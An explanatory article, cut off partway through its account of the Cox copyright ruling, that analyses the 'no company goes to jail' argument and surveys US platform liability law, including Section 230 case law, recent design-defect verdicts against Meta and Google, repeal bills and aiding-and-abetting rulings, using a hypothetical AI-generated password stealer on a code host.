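# Platform liability for users' actions and AI-generated material in the EU and the US, and the "no company goes to jail" argument

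## What the "no company goes to jail" argument claims

Platform liability law determines when an online service is legally responsible for material that its users supply. A platform is any service that stores and shows such material, such as a social network, a marketplace, a code host (where programmers keep and share software) or a model host (where developers publish trained AI models). The central rule in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, and in the European Union it is the Digital Services Act of 2022. Lawmakers assumed in both cases that users write the material and services store it. AI models complicate that assumption because users now upload text, images and code that no person wrote, and platforms increasingly run generators of their own.

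Suppose a user uploads an AI-written program to a code host, and the program steals passwords from anyone who runs it. One observer predicts that the host will soon ban AI-generated code because a court could hold the host responsible for the damage. A sceptic replies that no company goes to jail for what its users do, and expects the host to keep allowing AI-generated code.

The sceptic's "no company goes to jail" argument is informal, with no known author or agreed wording. Similar slogans appear in print. *Understanding Section 230* (2024), an explainer from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, calls the American statute social media companies' "Get Out of Jail Free Card". Such slogans are hard to test until their assumptions are written out.

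### The prediction and the reply as premises

The observer's prediction needs three premises:

1. The law could make the host answer for harmful code that a user uploads.
2. The resulting loss could outweigh what the host gains by accepting AI-generated code.
3. A company restricts material that threatens it with such a loss.
4. So the host will ban AI-generated code.

The sceptic's reply is shorter, and one of its premises usually goes unspoken:

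5. No company goes to jail for what its users do.
6. A company restricts material only when that material exposes it to serious legal loss.
7. So the host will not ban AI-generated code.

The reply's conclusion does not follow without the unstated premise about motive. The observer holds that exposure is enough to bring about a ban. Showing that there is no exposure removes that reason for a ban but leaves any others, such as reviewers who cannot keep up with the volume of submissions or customers who want code that a person has checked. Concluding from the lack of exposure that there will be no ban is therefore a fallacy, known as denying the antecedent. A more careful sceptic could claim only that the observer has given no good reason to expect a ban. That claim is defensible without any premise about motive, but it is not a prediction that there will be no ban.

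The word "legal" in the premise about motive also matters. A company's exposure is what it could lose over given material: damages, fines, legal costs, criminal penalties and lost business. If every kind of lost business counted, almost any commercial reason for a rule would be a form of exposure, and the premise could hardly be false. The reply is informative only if it concerns losses that come through the law.

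The observer's argument also has a gap. A password stealer would create the same legal exposure whether a person or a model wrote it, so exposure alone supports a rule against malicious code rather than a ban on AI-generated code. To justify the ban, the observer must add that AI-generated code is harmful more often, or that AI tools produce so much of it that a blanket rule takes less work than screening.

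### Two readings of the reply

People who say that no company goes to jail for what its users do may mean either of two things, and they are disputing a different one of the observer's premises in each case.

Some sceptics mean that the law rarely holds a company responsible for its users' acts at all (the responsibility reading). They use jail as a figure of speech and would say the same about damages or a fine. In the United States, the main support for this reading is Section 230, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *HR 117* (2026), an analysis of a resolution on the statute, describes it as having insulated platforms even in shocking cases. The EU's counterpart is the hosting exemption, which covers a neutral host that does not know of illegal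 material or removes it promptly after learning of it. If the responsibility reading is right, the observer's argument fails because its first premise is false.

Others mean that a company, even after a conviction, can only be made to pay money. On this punishment reading, the sceptic may accept that the law applies to the host, but denies that the consequences are serious enough to change what it does. The narrower point, that a company cannot be imprisoned, is undisputed. Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, calls it the one consensus in an otherwise fractious debate, and the reply *Corporate Incapacitation* (2019) calls it a "familiar refrain".

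The claim that a company "can only pay" goes too far. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview of US federal law, lists probation, restitution, confiscation of property and exclusion from some kinds of commercial activity alongside fines. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a court should take all the assets of a company that exists for criminal purposes. Thomas's own argument is that courts can incapacitate a company, meaning take away its ability to offend again, without prison.

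The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* covers the 110 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal year 2025. Judges put 76% of them on probation and fined 71%. The median fine was $500,000, but the average was about $38 million because a few fines were very large. In the Commission's tables, six money-laundering fines make up $1.65 billion of the $2.99 billion total. Twenty-three organisations could not pay their fine in full. Of the 66,662 individuals in the Commission's figures for the same year, 90.2% received only a prison sentence.

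These numbers fit the punishment reading only loosely. In 62% of the organisational cases, prosecutors had separately indicted at least one related individual, who could be sent to prison. The sample is also a poor guide to large platforms, because two-thirds of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, 7% were publicly traded, and the Commission does not collect data on the deferred prosecution agreements through which companies often avoid conviction.

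### Why the absence of prison might matter

In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), the legal scholar John Coffee works out what the law loses when it cannot imprison an offender. He starts from the economic theory of deterrence, in which an offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine (F) deters only when F multiplied by the chance of punishment (p) is greater than the gain (G), or p × F > G. To deter a crime worth $1 million with a 25% chance of punishment, the fine must therefore exceed $4 million.

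A company cannot pay a fine larger than its wealth, W, so no fine can deter it once the probability of punishment, p, falls below G/W, where G is its gain from the offense. Coffee's example is a company with $10 million and an opportunity to gain $1 million. At an 8% chance of punishment, the necessary fine is $12.5 million. The company could not pay that, so threatening a larger fine would not increase deterrence. Coffee called this limit the "deterrence trap". With an individual, the court can also threaten prison.

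The trap applies to offenders whose possible gain is large relative to their wealth, so it supports the sceptic's case less than it first appears to. For a company worth $1 trillion and a gain of $1 billion, the chance of punishment would have to fall below one in a thousand before fines stopped working in principle. Small firms and judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay what they owe, fit the model far better than the largest platforms do. Coffee gives another reason for weak penalties, which applies to companies of any size. Judges hesitate to impose heavy fines because the burden falls on people who did nothing wrong, including shareholders. Coffee concluded that prosecutors should pursue the company and the responsible individuals together, partly because the same evidence can be used against both and each defendant has a reason to implicate the others.

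### The older maxim

Coffee's title comes from a saying that writers usually credit to Edward Thurlow (1731–1806), Lord Chancellor of Great Britain, that nobody should expect a corporation to have a conscience, since it has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Corporations — No Soul to Damn, No Body to Kick* (2022) cites an 1852 edition of Archibald Alison's *History of Europe* as the printed source of that wording. Young's *No body to incarcerate* (2025) traces an earlier version to page 268 of John Poynder's *Literary Extracts* (1844), where Thurlow remarks that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned" and therefore do as they like.

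Even Poynder's entry is thin evidence that Thurlow said it. Thurlow had been dead for 38 years, and Poynder marked the entry "Miscellaneous", a label he reserved, according to the book's preface, for half-remembered reading he could not trace or for original matter. The evidence is weaker still for a popular addition, that by God a corporation ought to have both. Coffee thought it probably apocryphal, and Young found it in a 1962 dictionary of quotations, attributed only to an unnamed Western judge. The idea is much older than Thurlow. In the thirteenth century, as Coffee recounts, Pope Innocent IV forbade the excommunication of corporations because they had no soul to lose.

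In Poynder's version, which contains the sceptic's whole argument, corporations do as they like because they have neither a body to punish nor a soul to condemn. The modern slogan leaves out the soul. The lack of a body rules out only one kind of punishment. A conclusion about conduct also requires the lack of a soul, meaning the absence of any motive apart from the fear of punishment.

### Whose act, whose claim, and what the service did

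What a company can lose over a piece of material depends partly on who committed the wrong. If the code host's own staff wrote the password stealer, the host would face direct liability, which is responsibility for one's own unlawful act. If a user wrote it, the host could face at most secondary liability, which is responsibility for helping or inducing someone else's unlawful act.

Record companies won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider, because it had kept serving subscribers it knew were copying music illegally. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that knowledge of the copying was not enough to make Cox liable for contributing to it. That is a rule of copyright law, and other areas of law have their own tests. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright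 Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a company can also be vicariously liable for copyright infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to stop it, whether or not it knows of the specific acts.

Under US federal criminal law, a company is liable for crimes that its employees or agents commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, according to the Congressional Research Service. A user is ordinarily neither an employee nor an agent, so a host is not guilty of the password thief's crime merely because the file is on its servers. A prosecutor would have to show that someone acting for the company committed an offence, for example by knowingly helping the thief.

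Who brings the claim matters as much. An injured party sues for damages in a civil case, a public agency imposes fines or orders in a regulatory case, and a prosecutor seeks a conviction in a criminal case. One event can lead to all three. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a law review note, gives the example of the Californian utility PG&E, which pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire under an agreement that limited its sentence to a $3.5 million fine. PG&E also agreed to pay almost $2 billion in civil fines and settled with the victims of several fires for about $13.5 billion. The criminal penalty was by far the smallest of these sums, so considering only criminal punishment can miss nearly all of a company's liability. The note's conclusion is nonetheless closer to the sceptic's. PG&E's equipment kept starting fires and its customers bore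 much of the cost, and the note concludes that the law should punish the individuals who made the decisions.

A service can store a file that a user uploads, rank files and so decide which ones people see, or generate a file with its own tool. Section 230 protection applies to information that another party provided. Stored uploads fit that wording easily, but the output of a platform's own model fits it much less well. Ranking lies somewhere between, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate objects that platforms escape responsibility even when their algorithms promote harmful posts to children. Whether AI was involved does not determine who provided the material. A program that a user made with an outside AI model and then uploaded is AI-generated, but the user still supplied it. The same program raises a different legal question if the code host's own assistant generated it.

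### What would count as evidence

The responsibility reading depends on statutes and judgments about users' uploads. It weakens with each kind of material for which courts or regulators hold hosts responsible. The punishment reading depends on how large fines, settlements and legal bills are relative to a company's earnings, and on whether its executives face prison. In remarks reported by The Irish Times, Bruce Daisley, a former vice-president of Twitter, argued that personal sanctions influence executives far more than corporate fines do. If he is right, the fact that a company cannot go to jail is weak evidence about the incentives of the people who run it.

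Testing the premise about motive requires different evidence, namely the rules platforms adopt and how they enforce them. The Cox litigation shows why this evidence is hard to interpret. In about two years, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, and the record companies cited employees who wanted to protect subscription revenue. This suggests that Cox acted when money was at stake. But Cox also banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and suspended accounts, and it claimed that these steps ended 98% of the infringement identified. It took these steps even though, as the U.S. Supreme Court eventually held, it was not liable for its subscribers' infringement.

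Cox could not have known that at the time. The record companies sued in 2018 and won a billion-dollar verdict before the final ruling in 2026. Companies write their rules according to the liability they expect, which may be much larger or smaller than what a court later finds. A fair test of the premise about motive therefore has to consider what a platform had reason to fear when it made a rule. The early history of social media already gives some reason to doubt the premise. By the Center for Countering Digital Hate's own account, platforms built elaborate rules against harmful content while Section 230 protected them. The group adds that the platforms later learned that removals hurt their profits, and it says they now do too little.

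One platform that faced little legal risk and restricted AI-generated material for some other reason would be enough to refute the "only" in the sceptic's premise. Showing that legal exposure is generally a poor predictor of platforms' rules would require comparing many platforms, including some that faced similar exposure and chose different rules.

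## How US law protects platforms that host users' material

Under US law, a host's responsibility for a user's upload depends first on Section 230, which is the main support for the responsibility reading of "no company goes to jail". Congress wrote the statute in response to two court rulings, from 1991 and 1995, that had left online services better off if they never looked at what their users posted.

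### The CompuServe and Prodigy rulings

Libel law treats publishers more harshly than distributors. A newspaper that prints a reader's false accusation can be liable for it much as the reader is. A newsstand that sells the paper is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it. When online services appeared, courts had to decide whether these services were more like publishers or distributors. Two courts reached different answers, as Inserra (2026) recounts in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a defence of Section 230 from the libertarian Cato Institute.

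CompuServe, an early online service, carried a newsletter called Rumorville. A competing publication, Cubby, sued CompuServe over what Rumorville had written about it. In 1991 a federal court dismissed the case because CompuServe was a distributor and had no reason to know of the statements. The court thought that CompuServe, like any other distributor, could not feasibly check every publication it carried. But a service lost this protection once somebody complained, because it then had reason to know of the statements.

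Prodigy wanted to run a more family-oriented service, so it issued content guidelines and could remove posts that broke them. A user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of fraud, and they sued. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy's moderation amounted to editorial control, which made it answerable for the post as a publisher. (Porush pleaded guilty to financial crimes four years later.)

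A service that read nothing was therefore safer than one that tried to keep obscenity off its boards and missed something. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden drafted the amendment that became Section 230 to remove this "moderator's dilemma". The Supreme Court struck down most of the surrounding Communications Decency Act in 1997 but left Section 230 in place.

### What the statute says

Under subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps to create a post can become a content provider alongside the user who uploaded it.

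Under subsection (c)(2), a service is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It is also not liable for giving other people the tools to filter such material. Courts have disagreed about how broadly to read "good faith" and "otherwise objectionable", but according to Inserra they have generally sided with the services.

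The two provisions don't favor either keeping or banning AI-generated programs. A code host that keeps them can invoke (c)(1) against people the programs injure, and one that bans them can invoke (c)(2) against users who object. Congress wanted services to be free to moderate as they saw fit, so the law is poor evidence of which option a host will choose.

Section 230(e) sets out the exceptions, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lists in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, or federal civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Other state law survives only where it is consistent with the statute. Because of the intellectual property exception, Cox could not rely on Section 230 against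 the record companies and had to fight them under copyright law. Courts disagree about whether this exception covers state intellectual property law. The law professor Goldman notes in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that courts in the Ninth Circuit apply Section 230 to claims under such law, while courts elsewhere mostly do not.

### The three-part test, applied to one post

Suppose a user of the code host writes in a public comment that a named programmer hides password stealers in her projects. The accusation is false, she loses clients, and she sues the host for defamation. Under a test that courts take from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a 2009 Ninth Circuit decision, the host is protected if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

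1. Does the defendant provide an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did somebody else provide the material?

The host runs a website, so the first answer is yes. The second is also yes, because a person commits defamation by publishing something, and the programmer complains that the host published the comment. The user wrote the comment without the host's help, which answers the third question. The programmer can still sue the user, but her case against the host fails.

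The second question is harder when the plaintiff does not mention publishing. The Ninth Circuit looks at the legal duty the defendant allegedly broke. If the only way to meet that duty is to monitor what other people post, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Two of the rulings Goldman collects, both about local rules for Airbnb, show how fine the distinction can be. New Orleans barred Airbnb from taking a fee for booking an unlicensed rental, and a federal court upheld the rule because Airbnb could still leave unlawful listings on its site. Clark County, Nevada, required platforms to verify, monitor and deactivate listings, and another federal court accepted Airbnb's Section 230 objection.

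Now suppose the programmer writes to the host, proves that the accusation is false, and asks for its removal, but the host ignores her. Under the CompuServe ruling, the host would be a distributor with reason to know of the libel, and could be liable. Section 230 still protects it, because of *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit.

In that case, somebody had posted advertisements on America Online for merchandise celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements. He received many angry and threatening calls. America Online took posts down when Zeran reported them, but new ones kept appearing, and he sued it for doing too little. The court held that the statute treats a distributor as a kind of publisher, so America Online was protected even after Zeran had notified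 it of the posts. It reasoned that a service with millions of users, facing possible liability for every message, might choose to "severely restrict the number and type of messages posted".

Courts still follow *Zeran* even when the result looks harsh. In *Espinha v. Elite Universe*, a 2025 California case in Goldman's roundup, a website refused to take down posts accusing the plaintiffs of helping scam artists, even though the user who wrote the posts had agreed to have them removed. The court held that Section 230 protected the refusal. In the EU, a host that knowingly left illegal posts up would lose its exemption from liability.

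For ordinary uploads, then, the responsibility reading is largely right about American civil law. The law protects hosts even when they know about the material or profit from it. In *Zenon v. Google*, another case in the roundup, a New York court protected Google even though it had been paid to run a fraudulent advertisement.

### Helping to make the material unlawful

A host loses its protection for material if the host materially contributed to what makes that material unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share housing. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from menus the company wrote, and it used the answers to decide which listings people saw. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held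 that the company had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory material by demanding those answers. The company kept its protection for an open comments box where users could write whatever they wanted.

A host does not become responsible for a post just by helping with it in some general way. If the code host corrects the spelling in the comment about the programmer, it has not made the comment defamatory. But if the comment had said that she does *not* hide password stealers, and a moderator deleted the "not", the host would be responsible for the libel. The court used much the same example in *Roommates.com* and told courts to resolve close cases in the website's favour. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) quotes the court's warning that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

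In a more recent case, the US government sued EZ Lynk, which ran a kind of app store for programs that change how a car performs, some of which disabled emission controls. A trial court held that Section 230 protected the store, but the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit disagreed in August 2025. According to the complaint, as Goldman relates it, EZ Lynk had worked with a maker of these programs during early testing, about two years before its system launched, and the two jointly ran a Facebook group that helped drivers install them. The court inferred from those allegations that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers of unlawful software and had been more than a neutral intermediary.

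Goldman objects that every app store gives developers technical specifications and reviews what they submit, so the ruling could threaten all of them. The worry is reasonable given the opinion's loose language, but the alleged facts were unusual, and the court had to assume at that stage that they were true. A code host that offers everyone the same tools is closer to the open comments box in *Roommates.com* than to a store that seeks out the makers of illegal programs.

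Other courts have kept the exception narrow. In March 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against Meta over advertisements in which swindlers impersonated financial professionals (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). The plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads.

### Claims about product design

A plaintiff can also argue that the harm came from the company's own product design, not from information someone else provided. The Ninth Circuit accepted such a claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash alleged that the filter encouraged young people to drive dangerously. The claim did not treat Snap as a publisher, because Snap could have met the duty the parents described by removing the filter, without checking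 or deleting users' posts.

*Anderson v. TikTok*, which the Third Circuit decided in 2024, went further. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm recommended another user's video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 protects a service only for what others say. Under this ruling, a service can lose protection for recommending a post even if the only danger is the post's content, whereas *Lemmon* requires a defect separate from users' posts. If other courts adopted the ruling, it would expose social networks to lawsuits over a large part of what they do.

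Section 230 has blocked many other design claims. *Establishing Legal Incentives to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Sunderland and Jones, 2026), an article by two staff members of the reform group Issue One, describes a second case against Snap. A teacher had groomed and abused a 15-year-old student with the help of Snapchat's disappearing messages. The plaintiff argued that this feature was a design defect, but the court held that Section 230 barred the claim. The danger in *Lemmon* came from driving fast, whereas the teacher did harm through the messages themselves. This distinction has some logic, but trial courts do not apply it consistently. In 2025, a Rhode Island court allowed a design claim against the operator of Tip411, a service that passes anonymous tips to the police, although the plaintiff's injury came from a user's false tips. Goldman calls that ruling "clearly wrong".

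### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a design claim against social networks reached a jury verdict for the first time. The plaintiff, K.G.M. in court records, was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Thousands of people have brought similar suits, and hers was a bellwether, a test case tried first to help both sides estimate what the others are worth. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*).

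After a five-week trial, the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports a split of 70% for Meta and 30% for Google, which comes to $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

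Meta then asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict. It argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. Kuhl refused on 9 June and also denied both companies a new trial. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she noted that the jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what she saw there. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed on 13 July.

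Meta's argument has some force. Autoplay would not hold anyone's attention for long if the videos were dull, so it is hard to separate the harm caused by the feature from the harm caused by the videos. K.G.M. answers that Google could switch off autoplay without removing any videos, and the same kind of argument succeeded in *Lemmon*. Kuhl's ruling does not settle the matter, because a judge reviewing a verdict decides only whether the evidence was enough to support it. The appeal will be the first real test of the legal theory.

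No other Los Angeles jury had decided the question by early November. The plaintiff in the next test case settled with three companies and dropped her claims against Meta, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). The trial after that ended during jury selection, when Meta and then Snap settled, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

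Even if the verdict survives, it would give little support to the observer who expects a ban on AI-generated code. A person whose password was stolen was harmed by what was in the file, and a duty to scan every upload for such files looks like the duty to monitor that Section 230 rules out. Design claims give a host much more reason to change its features than to care whether a person or a model wrote the uploads.

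### A defence to liability, and the cost of winning

In federal cases separate from the ones in Los Angeles, state attorneys general, school districts and thousands of individuals allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of these claims and let others proceed. Meta wanted an appeals court to review that decision immediately. A party must normally wait until the case is over to appeal, but federal law makes a narrow exception for certain rulings that an appeal at the end could not put right.

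Meta's appeal therefore depended on whether Section 230 gives immunity from suit or only a defence to liability. Immunity from suit, which some government officials have, is a right to avoid trial altogether, so an appeal after the trial cannot restore it. A defence to liability protects only against losing the case, and an appeals court can enforce it after trial by reversing the judgment. On 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held unanimously that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. It dismissed the appeal without deciding which of the claims the statute bars.

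Meta relied on a sentence in subsection (e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that because the second half already rules out liability, the first half must rule out the lawsuit itself. The court thought that Congress might have been covering different remedies, with "cause of action" referring to requests for court orders and "liability" to damages, or might have repeated itself to be safe. It also noted that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to grant immunity from suit, as it did in a public health emergency statute. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

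Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a critique for the digital rights group EFF, responds by citing *Roommates.com*, in which a larger panel of the same court wrote that Section 230 protects websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The 2026 panel admitted that earlier opinions had sometimes referred to immunity from suit, but held that none had decided whether a company could appeal early.

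The ruling matters even to a host that is certain to win in the end. Inserra, drawing partly on a 2019 report by the start-up group Engine, puts the usual cost of a motion to dismiss at $15,000 to $40,000. If the motion fails, the parties move on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, and the bill can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Suppose a motion costs $40,000, the rest of a case costs $500,000, and judges wrongly refuse to dismiss one protected case in ten. A host that eventually wins every case still pays, on average:

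$40,000 + (0.1 × $500,000) = $90,000

More than half of that comes from the judges' mistakes. An immediate appeal could have cut some of it, though appeals cost money too.

The change is smaller than the reaction to it suggests. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset or permit an early appeal, although the judge in this litigation refused Meta's request for one. The Ninth Circuit had also never recognised the right that Meta claimed. But hosts in the western states can no longer reasonably hope to get a bad ruling reversed quickly.

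The ruling affected Meta immediately because the states' case was about to go to trial. Meta had put the states' demands at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). Little more than two weeks after the ruling, with the trial under way, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*, though BNN Bloomberg puts the sum above $18 billion. The evidence at trial may have worried Meta more than the lost appeal did, but either way it settled before any appeals court had decided whether Section 230 covered the states' claims. A company's exposure therefore can't be judged from the statute alone, because it includes what the company would pay to avoid a trial it might have won.

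### Defenders and critics

Defenders of Section 230 care most about early dismissal of lawsuits. A small forum or a volunteer-run code host cannot pay for years of litigation as a large company can, so it will delete whatever a complainant objects to, much of it lawful. Inserra expects companies with limited staff to remove material near the legal line as well as beyond it, including satire, criticism and academic discussion. He also cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups, which operated under the less protective copyright rules. That comparison is weak evidence, since a music service also has to license songs.

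Critics reply that early dismissal is the problem, because it ends a case before the plaintiff can use discovery to find out what the company knew. Sunderland and Jones give the example of *Doe v. Grindr*, brought on behalf of a 15-year-old boy whom four men raped after he met them through the dating app. The complaint alleged that Grindr knew children used the app, marketed it to them, and matched them with adults nearby. An appeals court upheld the dismissal under Section 230, so nobody established whether those allegations were true.

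Critics mainly object to the incentives that the law creates for hosts. Since *Zeran*, a host that learns of a serious harm and does nothing has been in the same legal position as a host that never knew. Suing the person who posted the material often provides no remedy, because that person may be unable to pay damages or, as in *Zeran*, may be anonymous. Sunderland and Jones would protect platforms only for speech that the First Amendment covers, and would require a company to prove that a disputed design feature is expressive.

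Defenders answer that liability on notice would let anyone get a post removed by complaining, because a host cannot tell a true accusation from a false one without investigating, and removing the post is cheaper. Under the proposal from Sunderland and Jones, deciding whether a matching algorithm is expressive would require evidence, so a small host would have to pay for the discovery that Section 230 now often spares it. The defenders are more persuasive than the critics except about companies like Meta, which can afford discovery and hold the relevant documents. The statute makes no distinction by size.

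### The repeal bills

Several members of Congress want to repeal Section 230 rather than amend it. On 17 December 2025, Senator Lindsey Graham introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) with nine co-sponsors, for a total of five Republicans and five Democrats. According to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office, the repeal would take effect two years after enactment so that people harmed online could sue. A House bill from Representative Harriet Hageman would end Section 230 sooner, at the end of December 2026, according to The Epoch Times.

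Neither bill appears to have moved beyond committee. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the Senate bill had not reached the floor by the spring of 2026. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry *Sunset Section 230 Act* still listed its status as "Introduced". In late November, Fight for the Future was still asking people on its campaign page, *Bad Internet Bills*, to oppose efforts to sunset the law. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

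If a later Congress repealed Section 230 without replacing it, hosts would again face the question that divided the CompuServe and Prodigy courts. An injured person would still have to prove that the host had committed a legal wrong.

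## Why losing protection does not make a US platform liable

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still prove that the platform did something unlawful. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' copying. Cox won even though it could not use Section 230 and had forfeited the special defence in copyright law.

A plaintiff must prove different things depending on her claim. Someone who lost money to the password stealer on the code host might claim that the host helped the thief. She must then show that the thief wronged her, that the host knew what he was doing and meant to take part, and that its help was substantial. If she claims instead that the host was careless, she need not prove intent, but she must show that the host owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss, even though the thief himself chose to steal.

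### Aiding and abetting: Twitter v. Taamneh

An attacker acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. His family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that lets US nationals claim damages for international terrorism (Akerman, *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS*). Since 2016 that statute has also covered anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that ISIS had used the platforms and that the companies had done little to stop it.

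In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. It worried that a looser definition would make ordinary merchants liable whenever a customer misused their goods. The defendant must also have helped with the particular wrongful act, here the nightclub attack, not just with ISIS's activities in general. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the oral argument, Twitter's lawyer points out that the complaint alleged no substantial help with that attack and conceded that the companies did not intend to aid terrorism.

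Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak proof of one requires strong proof of the other, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains. A court might need less evidence of what the code host knew if the host had written a custom installer for the password thief. If the host gave him the same free account as everybody else, the victim would need strong evidence that the host knew of the theft and wanted it to succeed.

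The family also pointed to the algorithms that recommended ISIS material to users. The Court considered these recommendations passive assistance because the same algorithms sorted everything on the platforms. A platform can therefore lose its Section 230 protection for a recommendation, as TikTok did in *Anderson v. TikTok*, without the recommendation counting as help to a criminal.

The Supreme Court agreed to consider in *Gonzalez v. Google* whether Section 230 covers targeted recommendations. It decided the case along with *Taamneh* and left that question open, because the complaint seemed to fail under *Taamneh* anyway.

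*Taamneh* does not rule out every claim of this kind. Justice Jackson cautioned in a concurrence that different allegations could lead to a different result. In 2021, the Second Circuit allowed victims of Hezbollah rocket attacks to sue a Lebanese bank. Transnational Litigation Blog contrasts the platforms with that bank. A bank may know far more about its customers than a social network knows about its users.

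### The billion-dollar verdict against Cox

*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement in 2013 and 2014. Their agent had identified subscribers' accounts used to offer music through BitTorrent, a system for exchanging files directly between users' computers. Cox responded with a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and, in rare cases, led it to terminate the account.

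A jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed copyright in 10,017 works. The plaintiffs had chosen statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of the actual loss. The Congressional Research Service gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The jury could therefore have chosen any total between these two:

10,017 × $750 = about $7.5 million

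10,017 × $150,000 = about $1.5 billion

It awarded slightly less than $100,000 per work, or $1 billion altogether.

The Fourth Circuit overturned the finding that Cox was vicariously liable, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed, so Cox did not profit directly from the copying. The court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which is copyright law's form of liability for helping an infringer. For more than fifty years, federal appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. (Section 230 has a separate material contribution test.) Cox knew which accounts repeatedly infringed and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

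### What the Supreme Court decided

On 25 March 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways.

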